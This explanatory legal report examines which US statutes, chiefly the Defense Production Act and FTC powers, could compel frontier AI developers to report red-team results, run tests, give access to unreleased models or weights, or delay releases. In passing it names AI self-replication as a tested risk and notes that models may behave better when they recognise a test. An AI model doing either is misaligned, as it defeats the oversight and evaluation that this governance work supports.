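# Legal authorities governments can use to compel AI model testing

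## What could a government demand, and what must it show in court?

AI companies test their most capable models before releasing them. This includes red-team testing, in which staff or outside specialists try to draw dangerous abilities or failures out of a model, such as help with a cyberattack or with growing a pathogen, before others find them. Governments want to see the results, especially for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Few laws explicitly require developers to run such tests and report the results to officials, so officials have to use older statutes written for arms production, exports, government purchasing and consumer fraud. They have tried this mostly in the United States, so most of the relevant law is American.

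How far an old statute carries depends on what officials ask for and on the kind of power the statute gives them.

### Six levels of access

Suppose an American developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in six weeks. Its red-team reports on the model are mixed. A government could demand any of six things from the developer.

1. Existing test records. The developer hands over the red-team reports as they sit in its files.
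2. Newly written reports. The developer answers written questions, for example how it ran each test and what it changed after a bad result. It knows the facts already but has to write the document.
3. New tests. The developer runs a test it had not planned, such as a trial of whether the model can guide a novice through a risky laboratory procedure.
4. Use of the unreleased model. Government testers get an account and put their own questions to the model before the release date.
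5. The weights. The developer gives the government a copy of the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds them and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards.
6. A delay or halt. The release slips past the six weeks, or never happens.

The demands get roughly heavier down the list, but legal authority to make one does not necessarily include authority to make the others. An official who can refuse a licence may be able to delay a release (level 6) under a statute that does not mention test reports, while an agency with a broad right to documents (level 1) may be unable to delay anything.

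### Four kinds of power

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the American statutes that might be used to compel testing. The paper, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, covers four kinds of power.

Some laws let officials order companies to provide information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can order companies to answer questions for an industry study without accusing them of anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct industry for national defence and includes a similar power to question companies. President Biden used that power in his 2023 executive order on AI to ask developers for red-team results.

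Other authorities let officials attach conditions to a permission or a purchase. Federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners already include clauses requiring the seller to report on ozone-depleting chemicals. Bullock and colleagues imagine a similar clause for AI that would bar a federal contractor from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until the model had passed a safety review. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract, but it can't as easily go without a licence if selling without one is a crime.

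A government can also punish harmful conduct. The FTC sues companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices, including practices likely to cause harm that has not happened yet. If the imagined developer advertised its model as safe while its own red-team reports showed otherwise, the FTC would have grounds for a deception claim. The case would be harder if the developer had made no promises. Punishment can also lead to later testing. Most of the FTC's lawsuits over poor data security ended in settlements in which the companies agreed to better practices and outside audits.

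Some statutes let the government order or forbid an act outright. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable. Bullock and colleagues point out that those orders served the law's traditional purpose of increasing production. An order to hold a product back would be a new use of the law, and a court would scrutinize it much more closely.

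### Why a right to results is not a right to tests

American courts apply a lenient test when an agency only seeks information, following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, an appeals court had upheld the order, and the companies had filed reports to show that they were complying. About four years later, the FTC demanded much more information, including each producer's prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC had not charged them with a new violation and was fishing for evidence of one.

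In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court assumed that the FTC's demand for information was a fishing expedition and still ruled for the agency. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a law enforcement agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority over the subject of the inquiry, its demand must be definite enough, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The FTC had never used its power in this way, but the Court held that an agency does not lose a power by not using it. The Court also rejected the two companies' challenge to the FTC's power to make the demand at all. A company that considers a demand excessive must first try to get the agency to narrow it.

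This works against the imagined developer at level 1, because a demand for the red-team reports on one named model is definite and the reports are relevant to almost any inquiry into the model's safety. The developer's strongest defence is to argue that Congress never gave this agency authority over the subject.

At level 3 the developer has a stronger case. The statute in the salt case let the FTC require reports and written answers to questions. One of the companies warned that, on the FTC's view of its power, a car maker might have to file its cars along with its reports. The Court thought the example extravagant and said the power would stop "considerably short" of it, but did not try to say where. The case did not involve testing, so applying it to AI is an inference, but a fairly strong one. A report passes on what a company knows or can look up, whereas an order to run a new experiment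 makes the company use its own staff and computing time to produce a fact that nobody has yet. A demand for the model itself is rather close to requiring a car maker to file its cars.

The distinction is less clear at level 2, because writing a report is also work, and an agency could phrase a demand for testing as a question about whether the model can do something dangerous. But the developer can truthfully answer that it does not know. To get a better answer, the agency needs a statute that provides for testing, inspection, or something similar.

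### The statute behind the order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials. It binds a private company only if a statute or one of the president's own constitutional powers authorizes it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize the tariffs President Trump had put on imports from all trading partners. The government had conceded that the president has no power of his own to set tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on the statute. IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, among other things. It lists nine actions the president may take, from investigating a transaction to prohibiting it, and raising revenue is not among them. The majority treated each action as a separate power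 and refused to read a tenth into the list. Judges who read statutes this way will be reluctant to find that a power to obtain information includes a power to order experiments.

Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency holds a power of vast economic or political importance. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The agency had used a section of the Clean Air Act only a handful of times since 1970, to make individual plants run more cleanly. It then based on that section a plan to move the country's electricity supply from coal towards gas, wind and solar power, which was meant to cut coal's share from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. The Court asked for "clear congressional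 authorization" and did not find it in the statute's phrase "best system of emission reduction". It was more suspicious because Congress had considered and rejected a carbon-trading programme many times.

Suppose the government used the Defense Production Act to bar the sale of any frontier model that had not passed a federal test. It would be drawing a sweeping new power from a 1950 law, uncomfortably like the agency in the carbon trading case. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because Congress rejected carbon trading but has simply not yet passed an AI law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) nonetheless concludes that the major questions doctrine, together with other rules of administrative law, means Congress must legislate before an agency can require approval of models. A letter asking one developer for its existing reports probably would not raise a major question.

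Officials usually justify demands on frontier developers on national security grounds, where it is unsettled how far the major questions doctrine applies. In the tariff case, *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett saw no exception for emergency statutes. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs or national security. The other three justices decided the case by ordinary reading of the text, without relying on the doctrine, so neither view has five votes. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, finds a second split, between Gorsuch and Barrett. Gorsuch would apply the doctrine most strictly where the president has no power of his own to act without the statute. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute sensibly in context,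 which makes results harder to predict. Del Terzo argues that under Gorsuch's approach, controls on civilian technology are more vulnerable to challenge than controls on technology with clear military uses, and a frontier model can fall into both categories.

Even where no major question arises, courts no longer defer to agencies as they did for forty years. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, and courts have traditionally given most respect to a reading that dates from about the time of the statute and has stayed the same since. A reading of a Korean War statute that officials developed for AI in the 2020s meets neither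 condition. The government is in a stronger position where Congress clearly left a choice to officials. The court then determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency's decision was reasoned.

This last check, review for arbitrary action, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It is modest because judges defer to agencies on policy and on findings of fact. If an agency with a valid power held up the imagined release, it would have to say what danger it saw and on what evidence, but it would not have to convince the judge that the model is in fact dangerous. Its decision would be harder to defend if it had allowed the release of a rival's equally capable model the week before and could not explain the difference. Congress has exempted some decisions even from this review. Del Terzo notes that courts may not review the president's decisions to block foreign takeovers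 on national-security grounds. A developer could also raise constitutional objections based on free speech or on the limits on searches and the taking of property.

Challenging a demand in court takes time, and the developer has six weeks. The FTC sent its demand to the salt companies in September 1947, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 1950. The tariff case took about a year even on an expedited schedule. A court can suspend an order while a case is pending, as one trial court did with the tariffs, but a company cannot count on that. Even a developer with a strong case may decide that it is better to hand over the reports, or wait a month, than to win in court two years later.

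### A verdict from 2024

Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers could not add up to full oversight, which they defined as a regime that tracks and licenses the hardware for frontier models, tracks and licenses their creation, and licenses their release. They said a complete regime would need new legislation, and they thought that in the vast majority of cases the executive alone should not create a licensing programme for a transformative technology. For parts of such a regime, they considered the DPA, export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal money and the FTC's powers the most promising, and they expected new uses of export controls in the near future. They did not estimate how likely any of these uses would be to survive in court, because too much would depend on how the government carried them out.

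They were writing in July 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own order on frontier models, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. But the Brennan Center (2026) reported that in the same month the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Soon afterwards OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which says the arrangement is effectively licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the same of a "voluntary framework"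 that the administration reportedly settled in early August and did not publish.

None of this amounts to the regime Bullock and colleagues had in mind, and their "no" may well still be right about comprehensive licensing that would hold up in court. But the government can do a fair amount about a particular release before Congress acts. In June 2026 it reached level 6 twice, once with a ban and once with a request.

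## Can the Defense Production Act force developers to report their test results?

President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask for red-team results. The section is a good basis for demanding reports that a developer already has, or written answers about them (levels 1 and 2), but a poor one for ordering a test that nobody has run (level 3). Congress has been renewing the DPA for a few months at a time since 2025.

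### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, as amended, allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president can use these powers "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. They also cover studies of how well American industry could support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated them to the Commerce Department, which passed them on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industry.

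Before officials use the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. An AI developer might argue that the government already has its data if it has given its models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Ball and Frazier (2026) point out in *Kicking the Tires* that the leading developers already do this. The argument would fail if CAISI had tested an earlier version of the model, or had looked at hacking when BIS was asking about pathogens.

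If a company refuses a subpoena, a federal court can order it to testify or produce documents, and can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is more of a threat because it would fall on the people who decided to refuse. Under section 707, a company owes no damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That would help a developer whose contract with an outside testing firm forbids it to share the firm's report.

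Section 705(d) addresses developers' concerns about leaks. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information it provides unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. But 705(d) restricts only disclosure, so it does not stop BIS, which also decides on export licences, from considering an alarming test result in those decisions.

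Section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure and substitutes a simpler one. The agency publishes the regulation, takes public comments for at least 30 days and answers them in writing. In urgent circumstances it can issue a temporary regulation first and take comments afterwards. The exemption covers only sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, and the provisions on court review start at section 701, so a developer could still ask a judge to strike down a DPA regulation as arbitrary. Section 709 applies only to regulations, so a subpoena or a single survey apparently needs no comment period.

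### From the executive order to the proposed rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition covered a model even if its developer released it with safeguards against such uses.

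BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as building such models. The department said little about the survey in public. Bullock and colleagues, writing that July, found only its social-media posts announcing that companies now had to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results".

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the survey an ongoing requirement (Federal Register, 2024). The public had until 11 October to comment, the 30 days that section 709 requires. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the proposal was not legally binding.

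The revocation removed the instruction to collect AI reports but left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place, so BIS could probably send developers another survey without a new executive order. BIS still surveys other industries this way. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the War Department and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in defence production.

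### Which companies the rule would have covered

Under the proposed rule, a company had to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations or planned one within the next six months. The same duty applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

Engineers usually estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

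operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so the formula matches the rule's way of counting.

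Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the rule covers it. Training a model with half the parameters on the same data takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which falls below the rule's threshold. The rule would cover the smaller model if its developer doubled the training data.

The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. A developer with better training methods could stay below the threshold, and never have to notify BIS, while building a more capable model than one above it. BIS expected to revise the figure as the technology changed. It also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the order set a far lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

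The cluster trigger was meant to identify companies that could train a covered model but had not announced one. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs stay well below a cluster's peak speed, so about a month is more realistic.

In September 2024 BIS thought that no more than 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the thresholds, and that virtually no model then in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. The duty covered the foreign branches of American companies and anyone in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese laboratory training its models in China.

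### What those companies would have reported

Companies had to notify BIS every quarter. A notification sent on 15 April had to list everything the company planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped doing reportable work had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. A single large training run therefore led to almost two more years of reporting, though a short email each quarter was enough.

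BIS had to ask about the security of the training process, about who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and about red-team results, including what the company had done to fix the problems it found. It could add anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. According to the Federal Register notice, the red-team results BIS needed included tests of whether a model:

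- makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finds software vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them;
- uses software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- can copy or spread itself.

This would have given the government a developer's worst findings, but not necessarily before the model's release, because the rule contained no waiting period or approval step. If the imagined developer finished its red-team tests on 1 June and released the model on 12 July, it would probably have answered the spring questions before the tests were done, and its next notification would not have been due until 15 July. BIS might not have seen the mixed results until the model was on sale.

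### Does the Act cover more than production?

Opponents of the order argued that the DPA is meant to increase production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument legally dubious, and it is a weak objection to reporting, which doesn't restrict production. Section 705 also covers any information that helps to administer the Act, including studies of industry, and doesn't mention production. The objection would be stronger against an order to hold a model back, since that would be a restriction.

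Mehra (2025) makes a better version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is worded broadly but stresses that the information must serve the Act itself, and so the national defence. The Act defines national defence as a list of programmes, including military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra thinks Biden's order was really about bias, job losses, labelling and other general social harms, and that the information was gathered to prepare for future regulation. Mehra also points out that AI was not in short supply, whereas presidents have mostly used the Act to deal with shortages.

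The closest precedent Mehra offers is *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton issued under a procurement statute. That statute let the president do what he considered necessary, in language about as broad as section 705's. The court still required a clear connection between the order and the statute's purposes. Mehra would require the same connection for an AI order, along with a specific threat and a tangible defence need.

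BIS answered this more specifically than the order did. Makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and network-defence software already use AI models. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needs to know what hostile groups could do with the models, to prepare defences.

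This seems good enough for most of what BIS wanted. Reliability and security matter to any defence contractor that builds on a model. Results on biological weapons seem less related to industrial policy, but the Act's definition of homeland security includes reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism. The passages on bias and jobs that Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections, which set out its general aims, not from section 4.2. They would still have helped a challenger in court because they suggest that the administration had aims beyond defence, but a new order could leave them out.

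Mehra's own brief suggests that courts would probably defer to a president who ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The government could thus lawfully require much the same reports under a different justification.

### Peacetime, cost and quarterly reports

Section 705 applies "while this Act is in effect", so the government can use it even if AI is not a national emergency. The Act's statement of policy also directs defence purchasing agencies to "continuously assess" whether industry can meet production needs in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Bullock and colleagues record that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that peacetime surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. A developer's lawyers would surely quote his remark, but it has no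 legal force.

A more serious problem is that regular reporting is new. As Bullock and colleagues point out, earlier surveys covered an industry at one moment. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Biden's order called for reports on an "ongoing basis", with no end date.

The wording of section 705 also supports BIS on this point. A power to require "the keeping of such records" by regulation makes little sense if it covers only single requests. The instruction to assess industry continuously supports the same reading, although it is a statement of policy and grants no power itself. Under *Morton Salt*, long disuse of the power would not count against BIS, but since *Loper Bright* an agency's new reading of an old statute carries little weight in court. A single survey like the one in January 2024 is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than the quarterly system BIS later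 proposed.

Mehra suggests that the reporting duties might also raise a major question, because companies would have to hire specialist staff and might release products later. BIS's figures don't support this argument well. It estimated that the new survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or some eight weeks of one person's working time. An agency has reasons to estimate low, and this figure covers only the reporting, not the tests themselves. But even ten times that burden would be small for companies of this size.

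Developers could raise a narrower, procedural objection under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets anyone refuse to answer a federal survey that lacks a valid clearance number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use its general clearance for industry surveys. Most of those surveys ask about matters such as employment, finances, supply chains and research, though some include "a few non-standard questions". Developers could argue that detailed questions about biological weapons and self-copying software go beyond that clearance. BIS could meet the objection by applying for a new clearance, though this would cause some delay.

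A developer might also claim that a compelled report violates its freedom of speech, a constitutional objection that does not depend on the DPA.

### Is a model a record?

Ball and Frazier are often sceptical where Bullock and colleagues are not, but the two groups mostly discuss different demands. Ball and Frazier wrote in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models. They call the DPA an unlikely basis for such a system. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, and think officials would normally use the title's information power to examine books, records and properties for weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

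A red-team report is plainly a record, so that conclusion does little to help a developer keep its reports private. It matters much more for access to the model and its weights (levels 4 and 5), where the government would have to argue that a model is "information" or inspectable "property".

The description of section 705 as marginal is harder to assess. Congress gave the president the Act's main economic powers in Title I, on priority orders, and Title III, on subsidies. Even so, a minor provision can still grant the power its words describe. A court would distrust the use of a minor provision to create a licensing system, but the proposed rule did not create one.

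No judge has ruled on whether the Act can force developers to report their test results. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit challenging the reporting order as of July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later. Based on the Act's text, a court would probably uphold a demand for existing results if the government gave a defence reason for it.

### Can section 705 require tests that nobody has run?

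Mehra describes Biden's order as requiring companies to test their models, as do Ball and Frazier. BIS worded its notice more carefully. For weapons, hacking and self-copying, the notice referred to the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen could truthfully have reported that it had no results.

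Section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports and records, inspect, and take testimony. It does not list testing or anything much like it. The subpoena provision also suggests that testing isn't covered, because it lets a court order a person to testify or produce documents. Section 706 lets courts issue broader orders to comply with the Act, but only to enforce duties the Act already imposes. The tariff case makes it even less likely that judges would read a testing power into section 705.

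The government's best argument for requiring a test would start from the duty to keep records. If officials can make a company keep records of its safety work, perhaps they can specify which records, including some that would exist only if the company ran a certain test. This probably goes too far. An order to keep the logs of every red-team test concerns only records, but a company could not produce logs of a test it never planned without running that test.

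Officials could also run the test themselves if an unreleased model counts as property they may inspect. The developer would not have to run the test, but it would have to give government staff access to the model, which takes the dispute to level 4.

Mehra criticizes Biden's order but includes compulsory evaluation among the lawful uses of the DPA. The brief's examples of proper orders include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. Such an order would require both new tests and changes to the models. Mehra does not say which section of the Act would authorize it. Section 705 does not seem to, and an order under Title I would need a separate argument.

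Reporting under section 705 depends on what developers choose to test, which gives companies a reason to test less if they want to avoid reporting awkward results. But developers also have their own reasons to find out what their models can do, and if one company left the question on biological weapons blank while its rivals answered it at length, BIS would know to question that company further.

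### An Act on short extensions

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. A 2018 law kept it in force until 30 September 2025, when Congress missed the deadline and the Act lapsed until November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence authorization bill in December 2025 moved the date to 30 September 2026. By mid-September the deadline had moved again, to December 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, and Trump was citing the Act as a power he already had against threats from AI.

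Congress renewed the Defense Production Act through the defence bill in 2018 and December 2025, so that bill is the obvious place for the next renewal. The text of this year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, section 705 would not clearly end with it. Section 705 says its power lasts until two years after the Act expires, but the clause that sets the expiry date ends almost all of Title VII and does not exempt section 705. A court would probably uphold the two-year extension, since it would otherwise have no effect. But the information demanded must still help to administer the Act, and after a lapse there would be little left to administer. Officials could plausibly finish an inquiry they had already begun, but a new survey of AI developers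 would be much harder to defend. A company that had unlawfully refused a demand before the lapse would remain liable, because section 706 preserves such cases.

The House is considering a longer renewal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and rewrite the information power, partly in the developers' favour. The bill would strike the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," from section 705. Officials could then obtain only what is necessary to enforce or administer the Act, and a developer could ask a judge whether BIS needs a report every quarter. Section 705 currently leaves that question largely to the president's discretion. The bill would also narrow the exemption in section 709, so that the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure would apply to DPA regulations.

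Other changes in the bill favour the government. The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, still a small sum for a frontier developer. Companies could bring challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so they could not seek a sympathetic trial judge elsewhere. The bill would not add a power to order tests, but it would create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would have to consider AI among other fields.

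The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. Nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

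## Could the government make a developer hand over an unreleased model or its weights?

For officials who want the model itself, Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which covers orders to industry, is a better starting point than section 705. Title I might let them use an unreleased model (level 4). It is a much weaker basis for taking a copy of the weights (level 5), and a government that took one would probably owe the developer a lot of money. No court has ruled on either demand. No public record shows any government forcing a developer to hand over unreleased weights, though a classified order might not leave one.

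### Querying, on-site testing and a copy of the weights

A demand for "the model" can mean three things. Officials might want an account to send questions to the model while it runs on the developer's computers. They might want to test it on the developer's premises, with tools that customers don't get. Or they might want a copy of the weights to run on government machines.

An account is the least intrusive form of access, and testers can learn a lot from it. But developers usually put filters between a chat window and the model. If the imagined developer's model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have answered. The developer can fix this by turning off the filters and supplying a version it has not trained to refuse. Other questions need deeper access. To find out whether a thief could remove the safeguards,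 someone has to retrain the model on a small set of examples and repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities. To check whether the model behaves better because it has recognized a test, testers may want to examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Testers can do all this on the developer's premises without taking anything away. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it against the model that later goes on sale. The best reason for a government to want its own copy is secrecy, because a tester who sends classified questions about nuclear weapons to a developer's servers reveals them to the developer. Security-cleared staff and a sealed-off computer would solve part of that problem. With its own copy, a government could also keep testing after falling out with the developer.

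Giving the government a copy of the weights would create a second target for thieves. The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If thieves had a 5% chance of stealing any one copy in a year, independently of the others, a second copy would raise the chance of at least one theft to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and by more if the government guarded its copy less well than the developer did. Baker (2021) suggested in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that Congress or the president might set cybersecurity standards for work under the DPA, given the run of successful attacks on American systems.

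Officials could learn most of what they want from on-site testing, with less risk than taking the weights. That also weakens the legal case for taking them, because a judge will want to know why a supervised test would not be enough.

### What Title I lets the president order

The first power in Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Officials do this by putting a rating on the contract, which the company can pass down to its own suppliers. The Defense Department uses this power routinely, on about 300,000 contracts a year according to Baker. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a rated order to an AI company would move the government to the front of the queue for a service everyone else also buys. That is not much use to officials who want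 an unreleased model, because it has no other customers yet.

To secure this priority, the president can also "require acceptance and performance" of defence contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Lawyers disagree about how far this power goes. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that the section refers to performance "under" contracts or orders, which may mean contracts a company already has. The acceptance requirement could cover any new order, or only new orders under existing contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the broad view, under which a company must accept new contracts even for things it does not normally make. Baker argues that if Congress intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

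The phrase about capability helps the government, since a company can be capable of supplying something it has never sold. But judges who wanted clear statutory language for tariffs and power plant rules would probably want it here too. The pandemic did not settle whether the government can make a company supply a product it has never sold, because Ford and General Motors, which did not make ventilators, teamed up with companies that did.

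The broadest power in Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Baker found almost no use of it since then, and suspects that presidents hesitate because the wording is so broad. FEMA did use it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country while American hospitals were short of them. As worded, the power might cover an order to set aside computing capacity for government testers, on condition that they can use the newest model, but nobody knows which conditions a court would accept.

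Under Title I, the president may not use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. An order for one copy for a government laboratory would not control general distribution, but an order keeping the model from everyone else looks much more like that kind of control. Officials would also struggle to show that software is scarce, since anyone with the file can copy it.

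A developer might also object under Section 104, which bars officials from using Title I to make anyone assist in the production of, "or other involvement in", chemical or biological warfare capabilities, unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. The developer could argue that this covers a compulsory test of whether its model helps people make pathogens. That argument seems a stretch for defensive testing, and the president or designee could overcome it by authorizing the test.

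A better argument comes from the Act's former Title II, which let the government requisition property and, from 1951, condemn it, which means taking it through a court and paying for it. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress would not have needed a separate title on taking property if the allocation power already covered it.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

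The government came close to using Title I against a frontier developer in February 2026. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that barred their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February, he threatened to invoke the DPA if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

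Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the next day that the answer depended on whether the Pentagon was asking for an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that the weights and abilities were the same and only the terms of sale had changed. The allocation power's language about conditions fits that argument. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the statute's breadth arguably gave the government the stronger position in this dispute.

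An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look more like a demand for a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) explain in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that this training shapes the model's behaviour throughout, so removing it produces a different and less predictable system. The government would reply that the Act's text counts the "development" of a critical technology item as a service, and that the president can allocate services.

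Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. This made Anthropic's position slightly harder to defend, because a government lawyer could have presented Claude without the last two restrictions as another version of the same product.

The Pentagon never issued an order under the DPA. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which is a purchasing sanction, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lee and colleagues expected the lawsuit to test the DPA's power of compulsion, but without an order under the Act, the court had little basis for ruling on that power. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Anthropic did not change its behaviour, though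 other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### A model that nobody has bought

The imagined developer's model already exists, though it is six weeks from release. The government would therefore have a stronger position than it would with forced retraining, because nobody has to build anything. But unlike Claude, which was on sale in February, the model has no customers, price or terms of sale for an order to adjust.

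The regulation on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), lets a supplier refuse an order for "an item not supplied". A supplier may also refuse an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A model that only the developer's own staff have used fits this second exception well.

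A developer could lose the defence by running an early-access programme. Ball and Frazier describe how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public but gave it to selected private organizations. A developer that does this has arguably supplied the item, and suppliers may use these exceptions only if they do not discriminate among customers.

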